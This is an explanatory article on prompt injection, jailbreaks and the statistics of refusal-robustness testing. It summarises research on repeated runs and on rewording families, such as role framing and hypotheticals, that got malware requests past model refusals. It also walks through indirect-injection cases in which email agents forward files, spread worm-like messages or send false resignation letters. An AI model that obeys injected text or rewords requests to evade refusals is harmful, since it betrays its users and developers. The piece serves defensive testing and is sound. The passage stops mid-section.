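# Prompt injection testing for deployed language model systems: what refusal robustness tests can and cannot show

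## Prompt injection, jailbreaks and refusals

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. The attacker writes text that makes the system follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user once the text reaches the model. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls choosing the name, which dates from 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Companies now connect language models to mailboxes, files and browsers, so a successful injection can move data or money as well as produce an embarrassing reply.

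Teams that release language model systems often test them by sending a hostile request and checking whether the model refuses. What this test measures depends on how text reaches the model and on what a refusal is.

### One stream of text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. That one sequence contains all of the model's input: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the conversation so far, and any web page, file or email the software has fetched.

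Developers divide the sequence with role tags, which mark each passage as coming from the system, the user, the model itself or a tool. The tags are also meant to show which passages take priority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a scheme in which the system prompt outranks the user's messages, and the model should treat tool output as information rather than as commands. OpenAI trains its models on an explicit order of priority, with the system first, then the developer, the user and finally the tools.

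But a tag is just more tokens. The model has learned to give tagged text a certain weight, and nothing outside the model enforces that weight. Ye and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which moving an instruction from one role to another often left the output unchanged.

SQL injection is a similar weakness that has largely been fixed in databases. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why the same fix does not work for prompt injection. A database can receive its command and its data separately, through a parameterised query, so it never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because it only predicts the next token. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that designers should treat the model as a deputy that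 has real powers and that strangers can always confuse. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also traces many of the security weaknesses in language model applications to this lack of separation.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a direct injection, the attacker is the person using the system. Suppose a developer builds a translation app and instructs the model to translate whatever the user types into French. If a user asks for a joke instead of a translation and the app tells one, the user's text has overridden the developer's instruction, although it has harmed no one.

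In an indirect injection, the attacker plants text in something the system will read, without using the system themselves. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One applicant hides a line in their CV asking for approval, and the model approves the CV. The recruiter may never see the line. NIST notes that in many such cases the user is the person harmed. When the target is an agent (a model that carries out a task by calling tools over several steps), the attack is also called "agent hijacking".

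A jailbreak is an attempt by a user to get content that the developer trained the model to refuse. In a mild case, a model declines to write an insulting poem about a named colleague, and the user asks again, presenting the poem as a speech for a character in a play. Because the user is trying to get around the model's training, a jailbreak does not require a system prompt to override or an outside document for the model to read.

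Authors disagree about what "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" mean. Willison distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection and complains that the meaning of the second term has drifted. He says developers who think it means tricking a chatbot into giving out a recipe for napalm decide that the problem is the chatbot vendor's and ignore it in their own products. NIST classifies jailbreaks as "direct prompting attacks" and reserves "direct prompt injection" for cases where the user's text is added to higher-trust instructions, such as a system prompt. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection only if the user's text imitates a higher-ranking role.

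By contrast, *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) uses the term very broadly, applying it to requests for ransomware notes, keylogger code and other malware put directly to two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The tests involve no third party or poisoned document. By the definitions above, these are harmful requests followed by jailbreak attempts. A published figure for resistance to "prompt injection" can therefore describe any of the three attacks, so a reader has to check who wrote the hostile text and where it entered the system.

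### The first account of indirect injection

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) considers attackers other than the person typing. Until early 2023, researchers had mostly assumed that the user was the attacker. Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models of the time, including GPT-4, and gave it tools to search the web, open pages, read and send email, look through an address book and keep notes. Every tool returned prepared content, so the assistant could not reach any real mailbox or website.

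In one demonstration, the assistant read an email containing an injection, looked up the user's contacts and sent the injection on to them, as a computer worm would. In another, it saved part of the injection to its notes. After a reset it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes, when the injection took effect again. The team also tested a commercial product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, by placing text in web pages where human readers would not see it. Bing Chat gave false summaries and tried to persuade the user to share personal details. It also acted on web page text that its filters would have blocked if a user had typed it into the chat.

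The paper reports individual cases without success rates, and the models it tested are long out of date. In the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, the injections lost much of their effect inside larger programs. The paper did establish that this route of attack existed. Developers have since trained their models against it, and Willison (2026) judges that this has made injection much harder against the leading models. He still advises against any deployment in which a successful injection would do irreversible damage.

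### Refusal and chance

After its first round of training, a model will continue almost any text, including a request for malware. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on human judgements of which of two answers is better, partly to curb harmful output, as NIST describes. One result is refusal, a response in which the model declines a request and gives nothing of substance toward it. Heverin distinguishes refusal from partial compliance, in which the model declines but still supplies some of what the user asked for, and from full compliance.

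There is usually no list of forbidden requests inside the model. Training has raised the probability of declining words after certain kinds of request, and software then draws the actual words by chance. The drawing is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. If the model gives token *i* a score *z<sub>i</sub>*, then at temperature *T* the probability of picking that token is

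$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

In an invented case, there are only two possible first tokens, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a compliant answer, and the refusal token's score is higher by 2. The refusal token then opens 88% of responses at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so Greshake and colleagues ran their demonstrations at that setting to make them reproducible. Many products run at higher settings. Because each token also depends on the ones before it, a different early pick can lead to a different answer, and the model may refuse a request on one run but not on the next.

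### The model and the deployed system

People rarely use a bare model. They use a deployed system, which has at least these parts:

- the model;
- the system prompt;
- the tools, such as a mail client or a file search, that the model can call;
- the filters, which are separate programs or models that screen what goes in and what comes out;
- the permissions, which fix what the tools may do and when a person must approve.

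Developers can change a model and the safeguards around it independently. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an update to a browser agent that included both a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. The agent is also designed to ask the user before it completes a purchase or sends an email. A later OpenAI feature, Lockdown Mode, works entirely outside the model. According to the help page that Willison quotes, it limits network requests that could carry data to an attacker but does not stop injected text from reaching the model. David C recommends putting most of the effort into controls outside the model, which follow fixed rules and still work when the model follows injected instructions.

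The same model can therefore be fairly safe in a system that only displays text and dangerous in one that can send files to strangers. A test that sends prompts straight to the model covers the first item on the list and shows little about the rest.

### The ordinary test

A tester usually writes a request that the model ought to refuse, sends it once and reads the reply. The tester marks the case safe if the model refused and unsafe if it complied. Heverin describes this as common practice in safety evaluation. To test more cases, testers run a list of requests, such as the 313 in StrongREJECT, a public benchmark that Ye and colleagues use.

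The summary figure is the attack success rate, or ASR:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{attacks judged successful}}{\text{attacks attempted}}$$

If a model complied with 6 of the 313 requests, its attack success rate (ASR) would be about 1.9%. A person, a fixed rule or another model may judge whether each attack succeeded.

Tests of agents also report an attack success rate (ASR), but they count actions, whereas StrongREJECT scores written answers. A 5% ASR on one therefore doesn't mean the same thing as 5% on the other. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich with simulated workplaces, banks and travel bookings. Each scenario pairs a legitimate task from the user with a malicious task planted in data the agent reads as it works. The attack succeeds if the agent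 completes the malicious task. Like the ordinary refusal test, AgentDojo scores each attack on a single attempt.

### An email assistant

The example used from here on is an assistant that can read an office worker's mail, search their files and send messages from their account. Its system prompt contains instructions to help with correspondence and to keep confidential files inside the company. In its basic form, the assistant sends messages without asking for confirmation.

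This assistant has all three features that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. Anyone who knows the worker's address can send text to the model. Real assistants of this kind exist. In a public challenge in 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email a test assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret. Willison reports that all of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed.

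OpenAI gives a hypothetical example in which a malicious email gets an agent to forward tax documents when the user has only asked for a summary of unread mail. In a test, OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email in an inbox, and when the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a letter of resignation. The malicious tasks that CAISI tried ranged from sending a harmless note to an outsider to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

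Few of these events call for a refusal. Under the order of priority that OpenAI trains models to follow, a model should refuse a user request that breaks the system prompt's rules but ignore a malicious instruction in a tool's output. If it ignores the instruction, the user gets the summary and the tax documents stay where they are. The table sorts the main cases for the email assistant.

| What happens | Whose text causes it | Does a refusal come into it? |
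|---|---|---|
| The assistant writes a threatening letter to a colleague | The user's; a jailbreak if the user reworked the request to get past a refusal | Yes, the assistant should have refused |
| The assistant reveals its confidential system prompt | The user's, by direct injection | Yes, declining is the safe response |
| The assistant forwards tax documents to a stranger | An email sender's, by indirect injection | No, the safe result is an ordinary summary |
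| The assistant sends a resignation letter in place of an out-of-office reply | An email sender's, by indirect injection | No |
| The assistant leaves a message out of a summary, or misreports it | An email sender's, by indirect injection | No |
| The assistant copies a hostile email to the user's contacts | An email sender's, by indirect injection | No |
| The assistant declines to search the user's files, because an email said that search was forbidden | An email sender's, by indirect injection | Yes, and the refusal is the damage |
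| The assistant sends a file to the wrong Mike | The user's, by an honest ambiguity | No, and there is no attacker |

The blocked search is an example of a type of attack that NIST lists, in which injected text disables part of a service by telling the model not to use that part. A tester who counted every refusal as safe would record this attack as a pass.

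## What one run of one prompt shows

Suppose a tester writes 100 requests that the email assistant should refuse, and sends each request once. The assistant's replies are sampled, so each is one of many it could have given. The tester can therefore learn a fair amount about the 100 requests as a set, but very little about any one of them.

### A probability for each prompt

Each request *i* has some probability *p<sub>i</sub>* of failure, which here means any reply other than a refusal. This probability depends on the wording of the request and on everything else that stays fixed during the test: the model, the temperature, the system prompt, the filters and the earlier conversation. A single run is like one toss of a weighted coin. Broadwater (2026) models safety tests this way in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, but notes that this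 is an approximation because conditions on a shared server can make successive runs resemble one another.

One run of one prompt gives either a pass or a failure, so a single refusal shows only that the prompt does not fail every time. A prompt that fails 10% of the time passes a single run 90% of the time, and passes ten in a row about 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>).

Single runs are more useful when the tester averages them over the whole set. Let *X<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if request *i* fails on its one run and 0 if it passes. The expected value of *X<sub>i</sub>* is *p<sub>i</sub>*, so for *n* requests

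$$E\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i\right] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

The measured failure rate is an unbiased estimate of the average failure probability. If the tester repeated the test many times, the results would centre on the true average, however much the requests differ. The estimate applies only to those requests in that set-up, and it assumes that the judge labels the replies correctly.

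### Two systems with the same average

Two versions of the email assistant could both have an average failure rate of 10%. In the even version, each of the 100 requests fails 10% of the time. In the uneven version, ten requests always fail and the other 90 never do. In either case, a single pass over the set will give the tester a list of about ten failed requests.

For the uneven version, that list includes every weak request, and a second pass would produce the same list. Chance determines which requests are on the even version's list, so a second pass would produce a mostly different one. A request with failure probability *p* fails at least once in *K* independent runs with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. With more runs, the number of requests that have failed at least once therefore tends to grow for the even version but stays the same for the uneven one.

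| Runs per request | Even version: requests with at least one failure | Uneven version: requests with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 25 | 93% | 10% |

In the uneven version, the ten bad requests may have something in common that the developer could address with a filter or further training. In the even version, no requests stand out, and a user who is refused can simply ask again.

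Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the general rule behind this example, the law of total variance. For a request picked at random and run once,

$$\text{Var}(X) = \text{Var}(p) + E[\,p(1-p)\,]$$

The term Var(*p*) measures how much requests differ from one another, and *E*[*p*(1 − *p*)] measures how much the outcome of a single request varies from run to run. The total is 0.09 for both versions of the assistant, but it comes entirely from run-to-run variation in the even version and entirely from differences between requests in the uneven version. Running each request only once shows the total but not how much of it comes from each source.

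The same split shows what extra runs buy. With *n* requests drawn from a larger pool and *K* runs of each, the variance of the measured average is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(p)}{n} + \frac{E[\,p(1-p)\,]}{nK}$$

For 100 requests run once each, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 3 percentage points for both versions. With 25 runs of each request, it falls to 0.6 points for the even version but stays at 3 for the uneven one, where only adding different requests would reduce it. A tester who has a budget of 2,500 runs and wants only the average should therefore send 2,500 different requests once each. Repeating requests is useful when the tester needs to know which ones the system is weak against.

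A single pass over a set of prompts can miss failures that repeated runs find. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to an old model, Meta's Llama 2-7B, at a temperature of 0.8, and a judge model found no successful jailbreaks. They then ran each request 100 times with its wording unchanged, and the same judge found at least one successful jailbreak for 25 of the 50. If all 50 requests had the same chance of success on each run, that chance would be about 0.7%, and a single pass over the set would find no jailbreaks about 70% of the time. The judge may have mislabelled some replies, and one reply wrongly marked as a success is enough to add a request to the count. A cruder rule, which counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave 50 out of 50, although some of the replies were incoherent or off topic.

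The number of runs needed depends on the failure rate. In tests of four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Broadwater found that estimates settled after roughly 20 to 50 runs per prompt. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) proposes replacing repeated runs with a calculation that follows the likely continuations of a prompt and adds up the probability of reaching a harmful one. This requires access to the model's token probabilities.

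### Larsen's 20 runs per prompt

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), first released in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, is the most detailed study of repeated refusals. Larsen tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with no jailbreak wording or system prompt. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). A seed fixes the sequence of random draws, so a new seed amounts to a new run. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled all 70,080 responses as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

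For each prompt, Larsen computes a Safety Stability Index (SSI), the share of responses that have the most common label:

$$\text{SSI} = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Here *n<sub>c</sub>* is the number of responses with label *c*, and *N* is the number of runs. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers, so its index is 9/20, or 0.45. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8. The index measures consistency, not safety, so a prompt that gets a harmful answer every time scores the maximum of 1.

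Larsen's flip rate is the share of prompts whose labels were not all the same. It counts any change of label, including a change from partial to full compliance.

| Model | Responses that were refusals | Mean SSI | Prompts that flipped in 5 runs at temperature 0 | Prompts that flipped in 5 runs at temperature 1.0 | Prompts that flipped in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 0.965 | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
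| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.944 | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 0.938 | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 0.938 | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Between 18% and 28% of prompts flipped, meaning their label changed between runs, depending on the model. Gemma 3 was the most consistent model and also refused least often, so ranking the models by refusal rate would not have predicted their ranking by consistency. Each extra run gives a label another chance to change, so flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs are not comparable.

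Some of the flips were only between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen merged those two labels, the average flip rate across the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. When he merged partial with full compliance instead, it fell to 17.8%.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1.0 increased the average flip rate from 7.8% to 19.4%, but the models did not comply more often overall. Full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at a temperature of 1.0, perhaps because some responses were too incoherent to help anyone. Broadwater also found that the average failure rate barely changed between temperatures of 0 and 0.8 for three models, and fell for the fourth. Temperature can thus change the outcome for many individual prompts while the average stays about the same.

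Much of the instability came from requests for copyrighted text. Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, with a mean index of 0.568. The figure was 22% for 118 requests about hacking and zero for 15 about self-harm. He suggests that this reflects the model's uncertainty about whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. Results would look considerably steadier on a test set without such requests. The sorting is rough, though. His counts of unstable prompts for copyright, hacking and misinformation add up to about 132, more than he reports in total for any one model.

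Larsen also checked how often a single run gives the usual answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, one run matched the majority label of all 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts. Three runs raised the agreement to 95.1%, and ten raised it to 97.8%. When he held the temperature fixed and compared one run with the majority of five, they agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at 1.0. He therefore recommends one run at temperature 0 and more at higher settings.

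Agreement with the majority is a lenient standard for a safety test. If a model refuses a prompt in 14 of 20 runs and gives harmful answers in the other 6, the majority label is "refusal". A single run that produces a refusal then counts as correct, although the model gives a harmful answer 30% of the time.

The choice of judge affects all these figures. When Larsen used Llama 3.1 70B as the judge instead of Claude, the flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 27.3% to 32%. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the responses that both labelled. Counting only the responses they agreed on cut the flip rate for the two models concerned from 26.8% to 17.5%. That drop reflects more than judge error, because the borderline responses that judges disagree on are also the ones a model is likely to vary on.

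### Why replies vary at temperature 0

At a temperature of 0, sampling is not random, so repeated runs of the same prompt should give identical responses. In Larsen's test, all five responses were identical for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B.

Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch whose size changes with the load. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and a different order can give a slightly different total because computers round as they go. When two tokens have almost the same score, that difference is enough to change which one scores higher, and the rest of the response follows from the new token.

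Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether the batch a prompt runs in changes how its response is labeled, using small models at temperature 0. He reran 55 prompts whose labels had appeared to change with the batch. Using standard software, 22 labels changed again, but none did when the software did the arithmetic in the same way for every batch size. When he read 63 apparent changes by hand, only 17 were real. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. He estimates that real changes occurred at a rate of about 0.16% in his first study.

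Developers can remove this variation, but the model then runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. Some set-ups are already repeatable. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) found identical outputs across seeds in all of its 12,018 comparisons.

The judge can also produce flips by itself. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, but Claude, the judge, gave mixed labels to the responses for nine of them. So at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 came from the judge.

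Commercial models also vary between runs at a temperature of 0. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes asking models to score the reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs on one occasion and 3 of 20 on another.

Even a perfectly repeatable test at temperature 0 would not describe a product that runs at a higher setting.

### Newer models

Larsen's four models were small and are now dated. Other researchers have since repeated parts of his design on models from 2026.

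Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts once each to six commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jordan then set aside the plainly harmful prompts and ran every other refused prompt four more times on the model that had refused it. In 399 of about 4,500 such pairs of model and prompt (about 9%), the new replies included both refusals and non-refusals. The count ranged from 9 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 144 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Current products therefore still vary in whether they refuse the same borderline request, but the result does not show how consistently they refuse plainly harmful ones.

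In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models, five of them from the newer Qwen 3.5, Qwen 3.8 and Gemma 4 families. They took the prompts that each model refused at temperature 0 and ran each one ten times at temperature 2.0. On average, 91.9% of the responses were still refusals, but 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent response that was not a refusal.

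These figures suggest that some prompts lose their refusals more often than others. If every prompt had the same 8% chance of losing its refusal, about 57% of prompts would have done so at least once in ten runs. Incoherent replies explain part of the gap between that 57% and the observed share, since they count as lost refusals but not as coherent answers. The temperature of 2.0 is far above what most products use, and some of the refused prompts were harmless.

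In a deployed system, a refusal may come from a filter rather than the model. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) examined 305 refusals by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one set of medical questions. In 266 cases the response was empty, which suggests that a filter stopped the request before the model wrote anything. Larsen's results are for bare models, so they can't be used to predict how consistently such a filter behaves.

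Some tests of injection are highly repeatable. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) covers attacks on Jev, a system that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of decisions. The researchers ran the same test three times, with five calls per case, and in 506 of 510 cases Jev chose the attacker's option equally often in all three runs. Testers have to measure the variation in their own system, because a figure from another system may be far off.

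### Sampling, wording and context

A system can refuse a request once and answer it another time for three reasons. The system may have produced different words by chance from the same input (sampling), the user may have phrased the request differently (wording), or the text around the request may have changed (context). Running a fixed prompt many times measures only the variation from sampling.

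A prompt's wording can affect the result far more than sampling. Heverin found that small changes to a request could stop a model from refusing it, even when the meaning stayed the same. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. On one task, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure outcome came first. A tester who repeated only one version would have got a steady result without learning that the order mattered.

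Context includes the earlier conversation. Jordan asked models for mildly contentious opinions, such as which advertising agency is the most complacent. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time when the question came first and 65.8% of the time when it followed a more extreme version of the same question. In the same comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%.

A model's behavior can also depend on the system prompt. *History Anchors* (2026) gave models a record of earlier harmful actions and asked them to choose the next action. Four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, never chose an unsafe action in 100 scenarios. When the researchers added one sentence to the system prompt asking the models to stay consistent with the earlier actions, the same four chose an unsafe action 91% to 98% of the time.

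An indirect injection itself changes the model's context, and a tester has to distinguish the effect of that change from chance. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) compares 9,449 pairs of runs in which a web agent did the same task once with an injection and once without. In 29.1% of pairs, the agent succeeded without the injection and failed with it. In 5.5%, the reverse happened, which the researchers treat as ordinary run-to-run variation. Some of the 29.1% is probably chance as well, and a single pair of runs cannot show whether the injection caused a failure.

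## Testing many rewordings of a refused request

A tester has to write and send different phrasings of a request to learn what happens when another user words it differently or when a user rephrases it after a refusal. Repeating the same prompt word for word doesn't show this.

### The procedure

Suppose the tester wants to know how firmly the email assistant refuses to write threatening letters. The usual method has five steps.

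1. Choose base prompts. The tester writes requests for threatening letters, sends each one, and keeps those that the assistant refuses.
2. Write variants. Each base prompt gets the same number of rewordings, drawn from several families. A family is one way of changing a request, such as giving the model a role to play.
3. Run the variants. Each one goes to the assistant in a fresh conversation, so that earlier replies can't affect later ones.
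4. Code each reply as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A variant that gets either kind of compliance is a refusal escape.
5. Summarise the results over all variants, and then separately for each base prompt.

With *B* base prompts, *V* variants of each, and *e<sub>i</sub>* escapes among the variants of base prompt *i*, the two summary figures are

$$\text{escape rate} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{B} e_i}{BV} \qquad\qquad \text{prompts with an escape} = \frac{\#\{i : e_i \ge 1\}}{B}$$

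The escape rate estimates how often a reworded request gets through. The share of prompts with an escape estimates the proportion of requests that have at least one wording that gets through. Like the flip rates for repeated runs, that share tends to rise with the number of tries, so it means little unless the tester also reports *V*.

Using a language model to write hundreds of variants is difficult because a well-trained model may refuse to reword a harmful request, or may soften it. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, used machine translation for most of their variants because translation software never refuses. To paraphrase a request, they translated it into a language distant from English, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back. They accepted the result only if its similarity to the original fell within a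 set range, since a near-copy tests nothing and a very different sentence may no longer mean the same thing.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, describes a stricter check. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of 285 prompts once. The researchers kept the 262 whose rewrites preserved the meaning and the task's constraints, read as natural English and really changed the wording. They read 50 of the rewrites themselves and found no change of meaning.

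### Heverin's experiment

Heverin published a test of this kind in January 2026 on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since superseded. His base prompts asked for ransomware-related text, code for keyloggers (programs that record what someone types) and other malware, and he checked by hand that each one drew a refusal. He used 65 base prompts for GPT-4o and 66 for GPT-4.1, with 25 variants of each. One reply was blank, leaving 3,274 runs.

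The variants came from five families:

- role framing, which gives the model an identity such as researcher or analyst;
- magnitude scaling, which changes the scope or the level of detail requested;
- constraint insertion, which adds limits, such as a request to keep the description non-operational;
- conditional framing, which puts the request inside a hypothetical;
- abstraction pressure, which asks for concepts in place of a concrete procedure.

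Heverin did not adapt the variants to the models' replies, and he coded the replies by hand.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Variants that got a refusal | 95.63% (1,554 of 1,625) | 94.72% (1,562 of 1,649) |
| Variants that got partial compliance | 0.98% | 1.70% |
| Variants that got full compliance | 3.38% | 3.58% |
| Variants that escaped (partial or full) | 4.37% | 5.28% |
| Base prompts with at least one escape | 27.7% (18 of 65) | 31.8% (21 of 66) |

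Both models had refused every base prompt when Heverin screened it, so a single-prompt test would have given each a perfect score. After 25 rewordings, more than a quarter of the base prompts had produced at least one failure to refuse. Most of these failures were full compliance rather than hedged half-answers (55 of 71 for GPT-4o and 59 of 87 for GPT-4.1).

Heverin also sorted the base prompts by keyword according to what they asked for. The flip rates here are shares of variants.

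| Type of output requested | GPT-4o flip rate | GPT-4.1 flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware text, such as a ransom note | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| Keylogger code | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| Other or mixed | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| Malware code | 0.0% | 0.0% |

He concludes that the type of output the user asks for predicts an escape better than the family of rewording does.

### Phrasing and type of output

The evidence that phrasing matters little comes from a chi-square test, which compares the outcomes for each family with what they would be if family made no difference. The differences were larger than chance would readily produce (*p* = 0.0087 for GPT-4o and 0.0012 for GPT-4.1). To measure their size, Heverin used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one:

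$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,(m-1)}}$$

Here *n* is the number of runs, and *m* is the smaller of the number of families and the number of outcome classes. With three outcome classes, 1,625 runs and a chi-square of 20.48, GPT-4o's V is 0.079. GPT-4.1's V is 0.088.

These values are low partly because escapes are rare. If the five families were the same size and all 71 of GPT-4o's escapes had come from one family, V would still be only about 0.30. A V of 0.079 is consistent with one family escaping 7% of the time and another 2%, a difference testers should care about because an attacker would.

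Results can also vary more within a family of wordings than between families. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) tested 15 prompts from three families on vision-language models that label material as safe or unsafe. Differences between prompts in the same family accounted for 87% of the variance in the models' scores, and differences between families accounted for 13%. If refusals behave in the same way, one variant per family is too few to represent it.

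In other experiments, a single kind of rewording had a very large effect. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests phrased as commands and rewrote each in seven other grammatical forms, such as questions and statements. They sampled ten replies to all eight versions from each of 16 open models of up to 70 billion parameters. Switching from the command to the worst grammatical form raised ASR@10 (here, the share of requests that got a harmful answer at least once in ten tries) by 15 percentage points in the least affected model and by 71 in the most affected. The same form was worst for all 16 models.

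Klerings and colleagues trace the problem to training data in which users mostly give commands. A simple classifier could identify harmful requests from the models' internal activations about equally well in every grammatical form, so the activations still contained the information that a request was harmful. But refusal also depended on the grammar. When the team artificially strengthened a feature associated with imperative verbs in Gemma 2 2B, a small model, the model refused every harmful request that had previously got through in another form. Training on more varied grammar cut the worst-case attack success rate (ASR) from 85% to 8%. A tester therefore can't assume from Heverin's weak family effect, which he measured on five families and two commercial models, that phrasing is a minor factor elsewhere.

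The evidence on output type is weaker than the table suggests, because the paper doesn't report how many base prompts each type had. The rates of 16.0% and 24.0% could be 4 and 6 escapes among the 25 variants of a single ransomware prompt, and 6.7% and 9.3% could be 5 and 7 escapes among the 75 variants of three keylogger prompts. Larger multiples of these counts would also fit. If the smallest counts are correct, the "other or mixed" group held more than 50 of GPT-4o's 65 prompts, and about five prompts asked for malware code. Five prompts picked at random from the 65 would all be free of escapes about 19% of the time. With these counts, Cramér's V between output type and escape would be about 0.1, barely stronger than the effect of family.

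The ranking may not hold for other models either. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reports that 13 models specialised for programming refused nearly all requests for information about harmful topics but were more willing to write the matching code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model. In Heverin's results, by contrast, text got through most often and malware code never did. A ransom note is not quite the same as information about ransomware, which may explain part of the difference. These results give testers good reason to report output types separately, without expecting other models to follow Heverin's order.

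### Refusal Boundary Entropy

Heverin proposes a single number for how mixed the outcomes are around a refused prompt, which he calls Refusal Boundary Entropy (RBE). If *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of outcomes in class *c* (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance), then

$$\text{RBE} = -\sum_{c} p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where a class with no outcomes contributes zero. This is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability in information theory, and its unit is the bit. It is zero when all the outcomes fall in one class and reaches its maximum, log<sub>2</sub> 3 or about 1.58 bits, when the three classes are equally common. For all of GPT-4o's variants pooled together,

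$$-(0.9563\log_2 0.9563 + 0.00985\log_2 0.00985 + 0.0338\log_2 0.0338) \approx 0.062 + 0.066 + 0.165 = 0.293$$

GPT-4.1's pooled figure is 0.346 bits, and about two thirds of the difference between the models comes from the partial-compliance term. Heverin also computed RBE separately for each base prompt, and the median was zero for both models because most base prompts had no escapes.

RBE measures how mixed the outcomes are, without regard to which outcomes they are.

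| Outcomes for one base prompt's variants | RBE in bits |
|---|---|
| All refusals | 0 |
| All full compliance | 0 |
| 95% refusals, 5% full compliance | 0.286 |
| 95% refusals, 5% partial compliance | 0.286 |
| 5% refusals, 95% full compliance | 0.286 |

If the assistant refused a base prompt but fully complied with every rewording, that prompt would get the best possible score. The Safety Stability Index that Larsen uses for repeated runs has the same property.

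Pooling creates another problem. When every base prompt has the same number of variants, the pooled RBE splits into two parts:

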